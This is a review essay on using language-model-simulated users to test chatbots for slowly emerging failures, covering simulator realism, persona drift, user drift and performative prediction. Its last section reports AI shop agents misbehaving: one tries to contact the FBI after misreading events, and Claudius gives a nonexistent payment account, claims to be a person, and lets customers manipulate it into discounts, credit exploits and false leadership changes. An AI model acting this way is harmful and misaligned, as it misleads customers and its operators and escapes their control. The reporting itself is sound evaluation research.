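Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that chatbots imitate users poorly because they are trained to be thorough, clear and agreeable, and keep those habits when they play the user. They instead trained a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, to write the user's messages in about 344,000 conversations from WildChat. A detector of AI-written text gave messages from the resulting model, UserLM-8b, an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real messages and under 4% for those from prompted assistant models. UserLM-8b was also much better than the prompted models at recognising when a real user would have stopped.

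With UserLM as the user, GPT-4o's score on a set of maths and programming tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. They may be right, but there was no comparison with human users on these tasks. UserLM also gave the assistant less of the information it needed than the prompted simulators did, and often added its own requirements, such as a function name. The score could have fallen because UserLM was realistically vague or because it is a small model that lost track of the task.

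Other teams' results for UserLM conflict. Liu and colleagues found it the closest overall to real users, although it was poor at deciding when to end a conversation and did not reproduce how behaviour varies between topics. Mehri and colleagues ranked it first of 24 simulators on writing and seventh on coding. In the customer-service study it scored 62.0 on the likeness index, below most of the prompted models. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM's difficulty following complex instructions, not to realism.

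These results may be compatible. Liu and Mehri both drew on WildChat, the source of UserLM's training data, and gave the simulator only a general goal. τ-bench gives it order numbers, conditions and fallback options to keep track of. UserLM seems able to write like a WildChat user but not to play a particular customer reliably. A safety tester who wants to simulate a detailed persona would need a simulator that can do both.

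Zerhoudi and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can improve a measurement as well as the style. They trained a small model on the human-written search messages, and the classifier's AUC fell to 0.45, about the level of guessing. Three human judges had each picked out the prompted simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but they picked out the trained one in only 4 to 11 of 30, where guessing would give about 15. A score of 4 is too low to be chance, so at least one judge could probably tell the two apart but mistook the simulated user for the real one.

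The researchers then ran each user's messages through a search engine and scored the results from 0 to 1. On the harder of two test sets, the human messages averaged 0.016, because the search found nothing relevant for 86% of them. The prompted simulator's messages averaged about 0.15, and on the turns where the human message had failed, the search found something relevant 57% of the time. For the trained simulator that figure was 14%, and its average score was statistically indistinguishable from the human one. Prompting the simulator to write short messages removed only part of the error. On the easier test set no simulator showed a clear bias, so the prompted simulator was most misleading where the system was failing people. The "real" messages came from the organisers of a research competition, not from search engine logs.

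### Profiles, mixtures and bigger models

*RealUserSim* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompted model but bases its personas on real behaviour. A language model extracted 7,275 profiles from more than 14,000 WildChat conversations. Each profile contains demographic details, instructions on how to behave and examples of what the person wrote, according to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026). The profiles raised the rate at which simulated users matched real ones across five kinds of behaviour from 24.2% to 45.3%, which is still less than half. On τ-bench, they lowered agents' success by a little over 3% on average and exposed three kinds of failure that cooperative simulators had missed.

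Profiles are also limited to the kinds of people in the logs. *CUEing User Simulators* proposes compressing conversations into a learned numerical representation of the user. A tester can then generate new users from that representation and translate them into instructions. This might create users who fall between known ones, but it is unlikely to produce a type of person who never appears in the training data.

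Mixing simulators matches real users slightly better than using one. Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, which reduced the distance from real users on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing works when the simulators have different habits, but many behave alike, and pairing two similar ones brought no benefit.

Waiting for more capable models isn't a dependable solution either. In the customer-service study, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, the lowest of the 18 proprietary models, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 72.1. Likeness rose with general ability only among OpenAI's GPT models. Mehri and colleagues found steady improvement with size in two model families, but in the Llama family an 8-billion-parameter model did better than one with 70 billion. Naous and colleagues claim that better assistants make worse simulators, but that is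 too strong for the evidence as a whole. How well a model simulates users also depends on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best simulator on coding conversations and among the worst in customer service. The newest models in these comparisons were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later ones may do better.

### What these errors do to a search for slow failures

The gap matters more in long conversations if a failure appears only after repeated friction. Suppose a chatbot starts agreeing with false claims once a user has objected to its answers three times. If people object in 8% of their messages, 43% of them will reach that point within 30 messages. If simulated users object half as often, only 12% will. That cuts the number of conversations that could reveal the fault by almost three-quarters, and a tester who saw few failures might conclude that the safeguards work.

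An agreeable simulator could exaggerate the danger of other faults. Naous and colleagues tested simulated users with an assistant that couldn't answer a question and suggested a different activity. GPT-4o, playing the user, dropped the user's original aim in about 29% of cases, and UserLM did so in about 5%. In a long rollout meant to detect delusional spirals, a simulated user that follows the chatbot's lead this easily might adopt beliefs that a more stubborn person would reject. Because agreeableness may hide some faults and exaggerate others, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every failure rate.

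Testers who want a simulated user to be difficult usually write that into the persona, but the model may then take an instruction such as "be impatient" to an unnatural extreme. *RealUserSim* calls this "Directive Amplification". The degree of exaggeration varies greatly between models, so the same persona can produce a brusque customer with one simulator and an absurd one with another. A chatbot that fails with the absurd customer may have a fault that no real user would encounter, much like hardware failures that occur only under extreme stress. The failure is still worth examining, but before spending much on a fix, a developer could search real conversations for users who behave similarly.

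Comparisons between models are more robust than estimates of rates, because an error that affects every model equally leaves their order unchanged. The correlations in *SimulatorArena* support this to some extent. In *AutoSim*, the rankings of 12 search systems agreed with those of human assessors on about 55 of 66 pairs in one year's data and 63 of 66 in the next two. But a language model produced those rankings by judging the passages each system found, and they were just as good without any persona, so they are evidence for the judge and not for the simulated user. The studies by Zhou and Seshadri can't show whether simulated users rank agents as people do, because people in each study used only one agent.

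Rankings can also go wrong if models differ in how well they handle users' objections. Suppose model A fails in 2% of calm exchanges and 10% of those where the user objects, while model B fails in 3% and 5%. If simulated users object in 5% of exchanges, A looks safer, with a failure rate of 2.4% against B's 3.1%. But if real users object in 30% of exchanges, A fails more often than B, at 4.4% against 3.6%.

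Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. The human check is quick when a task takes about ten minutes, as it did for Seshadri's participants, but not when a fault takes a month to appear.

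## Whether simulated users can change over weeks as people do

A simulated user could write exactly like a real customer on the first day and still predict poorly how that customer behaves on the thirtieth, because the customer will have changed by then. To stand in for a month of use, simulated users have to change in the same ways as people, at about the same speed and for the same reasons.

### What changes in a person

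Over time, people who use an AI system gain or lose trust in it, form habits around it, learn where it goes wrong, get out of practice at the tasks it does for them, grow attached to it, or stop using it.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research on repeated legal decisions in which trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of errors, rather than simply growing. The same mistake may therefore affect trust more in one week than in another. Skill can also change without any visible change in trust. In a study of chess players that the paper cites, some improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use an AI's feedback. A simulator that reproduced only how much people rely on the system would miss that difference in skill.

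People's habits can show up in the messages they send. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports on people who used a companion agent for 14 days. The number of characters per turn fell by about 4.3% a day, which compounds to about 43% by the last day, while the number of turns in a conversation hardly changed.

People also change at different rates. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people's sense of closeness to a chatbot over repeated sessions. The standard deviation was about 2.2 points for starting levels and about 0.35 points per session for trends. If each trend continued in a straight line, differences in trend would matter as much as differences in starting level after about six sessions. A simulator that gave everybody the average trend would mispredict how most individuals change.

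Some people stop using an AI system over time. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who answered a second survey about a year later had stopped using chatbots. Another 743 didn't answer it, so the share of the original group who quit could be from 9% to 72%. A simulated user continues until the program stops unless the tester writes a rule for leaving, and this range is too wide to be a good basis for that rule.

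### Why a longer transcript doesn't produce these changes

When a language model plays the user, its weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same from the first turn to the last, and only the text it reads grows. That text is enough for some kinds of learning. For example, a simulated user can read on turn 80 that the chatbot got a date wrong on turn 12, and check the next date it gives.

Other changes don't show up in the transcript the model works from. Someone who has let a chatbot write all their letters for a month may write worse alone, but the model simulating that person loses no skill and can imitate the loss only if something in the text prompts it to. The transcript also leaves out the time between sessions, when people forget things, get bored and talk to their friends.

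The tester therefore has to choose a theory of how users change and build it into the simulation. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust a machine in stages, with each success, and lose that trust through its failures. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) argues that this account may no longer fit conversational AI, and that people judge a system more by what it lets them do than by how reliable it is. After the same error, a simulated user built on Muir's account might stop using the system, while one built on the newer account might keep using it.

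Another option is to let a language model invent the person's life as it goes. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 days in which people's goals and surroundings evolved together. Its method produced more event threads that the paper's evaluator judged meaningful, and fewer near-duplicate actions, than four simpler methods. This is evidence that the story is coherent, but its events could still unfold faster or slower than they would in a real person's life.

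### Personas that fade for no reason

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play adults with strong, moderate or few signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each simulated person talked for 18 turns with a partner instructed to listen, ask simple questions and avoid influencing them, so the conversation gave them no reason to change. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the simulated person filled in an ADHD questionnaire. Three of the models also scored the conversation so far on the observer's version of the questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 36.

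The simulated people's own answers barely changed, but between turns 6 and 18 the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the strong persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. For the strong persona, ratings fell most with GPT-5.1, by 5.5 points, and least with Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 1.6. The personas had probably faded more in the later turns than these figures suggest, because the observers also saw the earlier turns. If a rating is roughly an average over all the turns so far, a drop of 3.5 points means turns 7 to 18 were about 5 points below the first six.

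The same split could mislead a tester looking for dependence on a chatbot. A questionnaire given to the simulated user might show no change, while a judge model reading the transcript might rate an initially dependent user as less dependent over time. Neither result would show how the chatbot affects real people.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews possible causes of drift. As the conversation grows, the persona's description loses influence relative to the rest of what the model reads, and training to give agreeable, expected answers may pull the model back to its default manner. Earlier research found significant drift within eight rounds. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the related idea that a model with no human partner settles into the character its training reinforced most.

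This kind of drift can be mistaken for a finding. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), simulated people's opinions moved towards neutral whichever model, network structure or recommendation system the researchers used. A change that appears under every condition probably comes from the simulator. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) advises researchers to check that key traits stay stable before they treat a pattern as real. For a long rollout, a tester could run the same persona for the same number of turns with a neutral partner and see how much of the change still appears. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) proposes measuring a persona's half-life, the number of rounds it takes for its fidelity to fall by half. A rollout much longer than the half-life would provide little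 evidence about the person described.

### Personas that react too little or too much

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, tested whether simulated people respond to what happens to them. They created 300 simulated employees and an account of six workdays for each. Each of the 34 models they analysed read the same accounts and rated every employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense of safety at the end of each day.

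In 72.6% of cases, the day's conditions moved the ratings in the direction expected from research on people. But the correlation between a simulated person's conditions and their state on the same day was only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published human studies. Squaring these correlations shows that conditions accounted for about 0.25% of day-to-day variation in the simulation and 4% to 49% in people. Changing the prompts or the sampling temperature made no difference.

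In 26 of the 34 simulated populations, the balance between differences among people and changes within them matched human norms, so the simulated employees were not simply too steady. Their scores went up and down, but the measured conditions explained hardly any of the movement. Some of the gap between the simulated and human results may come from the human studies, where participants often rate both their day and their state, so a bad mood can affect both answers and raise the correlation between them.

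Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested digital twins, which are models that receive a real person's earlier answers and then answer new questions as that person. Using a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, they told the twins the date or what was happening at the time. This changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less for three of the four models. The twins may have been insensitive to events, or people's own answers may have changed so little that this information could make little difference.

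Models also seem to flatten larger changes. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four models with two decades of surveys on values in 40 countries. The models understated real change, showed change where the surveys recorded little, and rarely reproduced a full reversal. Feelings about a chatbot over a month differ from national values over 20 years, but human trials also show reversals, such as the dip and recovery that Hwang and colleagues saw in people's ratings of a new chatbot. A simulator with the same weakness would miss them.

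Some simulated people change their answers even when no time passes between being asked the same question twice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared them with Americans who answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart. The real people switched sides on 8.1% of questions. Personas played by the model Qwen switched on 14.9% to 18.1% when common methods were used to make them more varied. With the model Gemma, most types of persona switched less often than the real people did.

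Bang and colleagues try to fix this by giving each persona lasting peculiarities, such as being more conservative on taxes than most people who share its politics, and by making its answers more consistent. Qwen's personas then switched on 7.4% of questions, close to the human figure, but Gemma's switched on only 0.4% with the same settings. A developer can't correct these errors with one fixed adjustment, because even their direction depends on the model.

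### Forecasting the same people's later answers

A more direct check is to give a model someone's past answers and see whether it can predict what that person said years later. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) did this in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, using a survey that questioned the same Americans in six waves between 1986 and 2019. Each model had to predict one of a person's 2019 answers from their earlier ones. The best of 35 open models was right 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another 5 points would take over 1,000 times as much training compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% on current trends.

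The tested models had up to 70 billion parameters and no training as assistants, so the leading systems may do better. The 65% also combines people who changed their answers with people who didn't. A model could get much of that score by repeating each person's last answer, which would make it useless for forecasting change.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from Dutch people's survey answers before 2023 and tested them on later answers. In one of the two tasks, the best persona matched 53.6% of a person's answers, compared with 47.8% for a model given no information about the person. The personas did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst for people with rare patterns of answers. Because the later questions came from different questionnaires, the study tests whether personas can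 predict answers on new topics more than whether they change over time.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes scoring such forecasts by dividing a model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If the model matches 68% of answers and people repeat 80% of theirs, the score is 0.85. Copying each person's answers from one session to the other would score exactly 1, so a model would have to score above 1 to show that it can predict how people change.

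### When the treatment changes the imagined person

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why a simulator's errors can fail to cancel out when developers compare two versions of a chatbot using the same simulated people.

The person a model imagines when it simulates a user can change with the system being tested, which Lin and colleagues call user drift. For example, a tester might compare two health coaches using a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. If one coach discusses exercise and physical condition in technical terms and the other speaks more generally, the model may play a serious athlete with the first and a less active man with the second to keep each conversation coherent. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

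Let *A* be the version of the chatbot, *L* the traits written in the persona, *X* all the person's traits, including unwritten ones, and *Y* the outcome. In a randomised trial with people, the average outcome under version *a* is

E[*Y*(*a*) | *L*] = Σ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *X*, *L*] P(*X* | *L*)

where the sum runs over all possible values of *X*. In the simulation it is

E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *L*] = Σ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *X*, *L*] P(*X* | *A* = *a*, *L*)

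The two differ only in the last term. In the trial, chance decides who gets which coach, so the coach reveals nothing about the person. But the model learned from text in which people choose what they use, and athletes are more likely than others to end up in technical conversations about training. The model therefore treats the technical coach as evidence that the user is an athlete. The result is

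simulated effect = true effect + selection bias

In an invented example, athletes rate every coach 6 out of 10, less active people rate every coach 8, and two coaches are equally good. The model simulates an athlete 70% of the time with the technical coach and 30% of the time with the general one. The technical coach then averages 6.6 and the general coach 7.4, so the general coach appears 0.8 points better entirely because of bias.

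To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things that the treatment couldn't have changed, such as their race or citizenship. In epidemiology these are called negative control outcomes. The researchers measure the gap between the two groups' answers with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(*Z* | *A* = 1, *L*) − P(*Z* | *A* = 0, *L*)|

Here *Z* is the answer, and the distance ranges from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups with no answers in common. In the invented example, the distance would be 0.4 for a question about being an athlete.

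The experiments used a survey question about illegal immigration, asked after one of two leading statements, and conversations in which a chatbot recommended a book or film with a positive or negative slant. Most models played 100 personas 30 times under each condition. The groups' answers to the control questions differed substantially in most cases, though two of the smaller models showed very little drift with films.

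Even without drift, chance produces some distance. For a question with two equally likely answers, the average distance is about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition. Gemini 3 Flash had only five runs, so its average distance would be about 0.25.

The proposed remedy is to add detail to the persona. After each round, the researchers ask the simulated users about further traits, pick one set of answers at random from the two conditions combined, add it to the persona in both, and restart the conversations. Adding general traits such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse. Adding traits closely related to the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants, usually reduced it, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little improvement in the recommendation tasks. A fuller description may also make a model's answers more consistent, which would lower the distance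 that arises by chance and could account for part of the reduction.

These results give stronger evidence of drift than of how much it biases the estimates. The estimated treatment effects shifted over the first few rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had distorted the early estimates. No people took part, so the true effects and the error in the final estimates are unknown. The distance between the groups measures how different the imagined people are, but a large difference in an irrelevant trait would not bias the estimates.

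The simulator's abilities can also depend on the treatment. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of workflows when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when it restated what it had just tried. The assistant's replies served as the simulated user's memory. A person who remembered those attempts would probably gain less from the reminders.

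Differences between simulated users are harder to explain when the simulation covers a month, because loneliness, trust and reliance on friends can change in that time, while race and citizenship normally don't. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), for example, cites a 10.3% fall in people's preference for human support over 28 days. If simulated users of a warmer chatbot end the month lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or the model may have imagined lonelier people from the start. Testers can't use loneliness as a control question here because it is the outcome. Writing "you are lonely" into both personas could also stop the simulation from showing any change. Testers could instead describe how lonely the person was before the month began, and ask about loneliness again after the first message, when a real effect would still be small.

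### How one assumed number can decide the month

The speed of change matters as much as the kind of person. As an illustration, suppose that attachment to a chatbot starts at zero, gains one unit a day and loses a fraction *b* of its level each day:

attachment tomorrow = (1 − *b*) × attachment today + 1

After *n* days the level is [1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*]/*b*. The table compares slow fading with fast fading.

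| Day | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 15.7 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 19.8 | 5.0 |

The levels differ by 8% after two days, but after 30 days one is three times the other. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one unit, a study would need about 700 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the two-day difference. A tester with only two days of observations could therefore choose either value of *b*, and that choice would determine whether the simulated month looked alarming.

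Repeating a simulation doesn't show whether its users change at the same speed as real people. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes 20 simulated students over 50 days, with "AI dependence" as one of the program's variables. The researchers repeated the simulation with ten classrooms to get confidence intervals, but these would be just as narrow if the program made dependence fade faster or slower than it does in real students.

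If the equation is right, a week of human data would easily distinguish the two values of *b*. But the equation makes attachment rise fastest at the start whatever the value of *b*, so it can't reproduce a result from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. In that trial, people's distress at the end of their conversations rose mainly in the final week, perhaps because they were about to lose access.

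### What a simulator could learn from people's histories

Defenders of simulation can reply that developers don't have to guess how users will change, because a simulator fitted to records of how people changed can estimate the cases that fall between the recorded ones.

Some evidence suggests that simulated users can change over weeks as people do. *Point of Order* (2025) compared personas trained on records of real civic meetings with personas that relied on prompts alone. It measured how much easier or harder it became to tell who was speaking as the simulation went on. Training cut the average change from 0.128 to 0.080 and helped in 12 of 18 comparisons. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) gave models several waves of survey history along with social events, which improved their forecasts of groups' values by up to 31% on familiar questions and 34% on new ones. These gains are for groups,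 not individuals.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, goes further and blames much of the reported failure on asking an assistant model to play a user. Kang prefers base models and gives them a long life story to continue, which brought their answers closer to those of real survey groups. This method may well make the models less likely to fall into an assistant's default manner, but we can't tell from a better description of someone's past how fast that person will become attached to a new product.

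In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults had short weekday sessions with an AI set to one of five levels of warmth. A simulator fitted to the trial's records could reasonably estimate the effect of a level between two that were tested, or the state of an average user after two and a half weeks. It would still need data from several levels, because attachment peaked at a middle level.

The same simulator would be extrapolating if a developer used it to predict the sixth month of use, or the behavior of teenagers, people who talk 14 hours a day, or users of a chatbot that starts conversations itself. It would also be extrapolating for a new model that combined warmth with a habit no tested version had. A good fit to the old data doesn't show that these predictions would be accurate. Two values of *b* can fit the first days almost equally well but predict different results for the month, and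 two more elaborate simulators can fit the first month almost equally well but predict different results for the first year.

### A test with frozen forecasts

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by using a simulator to forecast the results of a human trial before it happens. They would choose several versions of a chatbot, including one whose behaviour the simulator's data don't cover, and forecast the weekly results for people using each version over a month. They would publish these forecasts, along with the simulator's model version, personas and prompts, before randomly assigning people to the chatbot versions and starting the trial.

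The trial by Kirk and colleagues would be a good template. They registered their plans in advance, checked on 297 other people that their method raised the model's warmth in even steps without making it less coherent, and ran a second trial in which people had only one session. Comparing simulated users with the people in that second trial as well would show whether the simulator can separate the effect of a month from that of a first impression.

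The direction of a change is the easiest thing for simulated users to get right, so it should count least when judging them. Bang and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which news-style messages about topics such as crime or health care shifted people's views on government spending. Qwen's ordinary personas matched the human pattern across topics well, with a correlation of 0.85. But on average, a message shifted the personas' views on its own topic by 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 in people. A developer who checked only the pattern would have approved a simulator that reacted about six times too strongly. Vaid and Whillans found that simulated reactions matched the direction of human reactions well but were far too weak.

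Timing should be scored separately, because two forecasts can predict the same result at day 30 but different changes along the way. The researchers could compare the week in which each group reaches half of its final change. That comparison is more useful than the final average to a developer deciding whether a two-week trial would be long enough.

The forecasts should also cover the most affected tenth of users. Average distress rises by 1 point over a month whether every user's distress rises by 1 point or a tenth of users' distress rises by 10, but the second case is far more worrying. Simulators may be weakest at predicting what happens to these users. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real activity logs and found that the models converged on a positive, average person and lost rare and negative behaviour.

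This part needs a large trial. With about 400 people in a group, as Kirk and colleagues had, and normally distributed results, the standard error is about 0.05 standard deviations for the average and about 0.085 for the 90th percentile. The researchers would also have to forecast who drops out, since the most affected people may be the most likely to leave or to stay.

The simulator is worth using only if it predicts better than simple forecasts do. One such forecast is that nothing will change, and OpenAI's replay method failed to beat it overall. Another extends a straight line through the first week of human results. If that line predicts as well as the simulator, a developer would learn more from a week with volunteers than from any number of simulated months.

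Several studies have carried out parts of this test. Bang and colleagues cover direction and size, but only for a single message. Ziems and colleagues follow the same people over time, but without an experiment. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compares simulated users with published human results on a single choice, whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. The human results in these comparisons already existed, so some of them could have been in a model's training data. Recording the forecasts before a trial starts, and leaving them unchanged, avoids this problem.

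*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests something closer to adaptation, using simulated users built from recorded sessions with coding agents. It checks whether they reply as the real person did, whether they still do so when researchers reword the session, and whether they respond appropriately when the agent behaves differently. For instance, if the real person objected to a code change, the simulated user shouldn't object when the agent doesn't make that change. A month-long trial would apply this last check to the person's habits and feelings, with real people in each group to show what the appropriate response is.

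## Changes in use after release, and models that recognise a test

A simulator could correctly forecast every week of a month-long trial and still be wrong about a month of use after release. In a trial, researchers choose who takes part, what the chatbot can do and what people talk to it about. All of this changes after release.

Sometimes the mix of users or topics shifts, as when students come back in September or a company starts selling its chatbot in Kenya. Old records contain some conversations like the new ones, so a tester who can guess the new proportions can correct the forecast by reweighting those records, as in importance sampling.

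People sometimes start using a system in new ways after a company connects its chatbot to customers' bank accounts, a new law takes effect, or someone discovers a use that the developer never thought of. Reweighting the records doesn't help, because they contain no examples of these uses. A tester can invent examples but has no data on how common the uses will be.

Releasing a system can also change how people behave. They hand more work to a system that has improved, and they look for weak points in one that gives things away. No record of these reactions exists before the release.

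### When the release changes the data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described this last kind of change mathematically. One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it expects to default. The extra interest makes them more likely to default, so the bank's later data partly reflect its own predictions.

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that turn up once the model is in use. Let ℓ(*Z*; θ) be the loss when model θ handles case *Z*. A developer who is about to replace model θ₁ with θ₂ wants to know

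PR(θ₂) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ₂)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ₂)

but can only measure

DPR(θ₁, θ₂) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ₂)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ₁)

Perdomo and colleagues call the first quantity the performative risk and the second the decoupled performative risk. If the loss is 1 for a bad reply and 0 otherwise, these are the actual and forecast rates of bad replies in OpenAI's conversation replay. Simulated users built from old logs have the same limitation.

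As an invented example, suppose people give an AI agent two kinds of job. They check the small jobs themselves, and both the old and the new model fail on 0.1% of these. They hand over the big jobs entirely, and the old model fails on 5% of these and the new one on 2%. At first people hand over 10% of their jobs. As they notice the improvement, this share rises steadily to 40% over six months.

| Model and time | Jobs handed over | Failures across all jobs |
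|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 0.59% |
| New model, tested on the old jobs | 10% | 0.29% |
| New model, two weeks after release | 12% | 0.33% |
| New model, six months after release | 40% | 0.86% |

The test forecasts that failures will halve, and two weeks after release the forecast looks nearly right. After six months the failure rate is three times the forecast and well above the old model's, although the new model is at least as good at both kinds of job. People may still be better off, since the agent now does four times as many big jobs for them. But a developer who had planned for a 0.29% failure rate would have too few staff to handle the failures.

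The last two rows also break the assumption in Perdomo and colleagues' framework that a given model always leads to the same distribution of data, whenever a developer deploys it. The assumption fails when people take six months to change their habits, or when outside events change the data. To cover failures that surface slowly, the distribution would have to depend on time as well as on the model.

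Their main results also assume that similar models lead to similar data. If this holds strongly enough, and the loss function is well behaved, a developer who keeps retraining on the newest data will settle on a model that is optimal for the data it produces. The assumption is reasonable for small updates, but people may check every payment an agent makes until errors become rare, and then stop checking altogether. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) builds on newer work that allows such jumps, where the goal is to find a random mixture of models that stays nearly optimal for the data it produces.

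None of this gives a forecast before the first release. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which a developer optimises a model, deploys it, and then faces a changed data distribution. The developer learns what distribution follows a model's release by deploying that model.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had them run both simulated and real vending businesses, so its records allow a rough comparison. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original simulation. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The longest, by OpenAI's o3-mini, covered 222 simulated days. Most runs took five to ten hours, so if the o3-mini run took ten, simulated time passed about 530 times as fast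 as real time.

Most of the failures involved losing track of events. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in what Backlund and Petersson call "meltdown" loops. In one run of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its stock had arrived when it hadn't. It then decided to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model on average, but even it stopped making sales after an average of 102 days. The breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a shorter test couldn't have reproduced them just by filling it sooner.

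A formula simulated the shoppers: it multiplied each product's normal sales by factors for price, weather, day of the week and variety, and added some noise. The suppliers were more lifelike, because GPT-4o wrote their emails using information about real wholesalers. But shoppers couldn't write to the agent, and the formula didn't adapt to anything the agent had done before.

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Customers could message the agent, nicknamed Claudius, on the company's chat system. Anthropic reports some failures that resemble the simulated breakdowns. Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and for a day it claimed to be a person who would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods.

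Customers caused other losses by talking Claudius into offering discount codes, and other people used those discounts to get their own prices lowered. Claudius also gave away goods, including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made no sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

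By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that most of the agents running these machines faced several attempts a day to trick them. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer saw the offer, bought a thousand of these credits, and persuaded the agent to let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he had just bought. A demand formula can't simulate a customer who notices a mistake and exploits it on a larger scale, as the second customer did.

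In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive, and the shop began to make money. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive arrived, although refunds tripled. It attributes part of the shop's recovery to customers tiring of asking for deals, largely because they had "moved on to other tricks". One customer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance. Both agents were ready to sign it until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Another customer convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted on the chief executive's name, and Claudius eventually announced that an employee was now in charge of the business.

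Eventually even the tricks slowed down, because the staff had got used to the shop. Anyone watching only the office's sales could have mistaken their boredom for an improvement in the agent. Anthropic then put Claudius in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where people were new to it. The newspaper's account of its three weeks with the agent, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes collapsing profits and a successful boardroom coup against the AI chief executive. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the project's losses at over $1,000.

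The simulation and the shop differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison between 222 simulated days and what real customers found almost at once. They used different models and tools, and there was only one shop, compared with five simulated runs per model. The real customers worked at an AI company and enjoyed breaking things, which Andon Labs admits may have made the test less realistic. Most importantly, the simulated shoppers had no way to send a message, so the simulation couldn't have revealed an agent that gives in to haggling, however long it ran. Language models playing hagglers might have exposed the discount problem in an afternoon. It is harder to say whether they would also have produced the onion contracts and invented votes. To find out, Andon Labs would need to give the same agent the same tools in both settings, write the simulated customers before opening the shop,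 and compare the two lists of failures.

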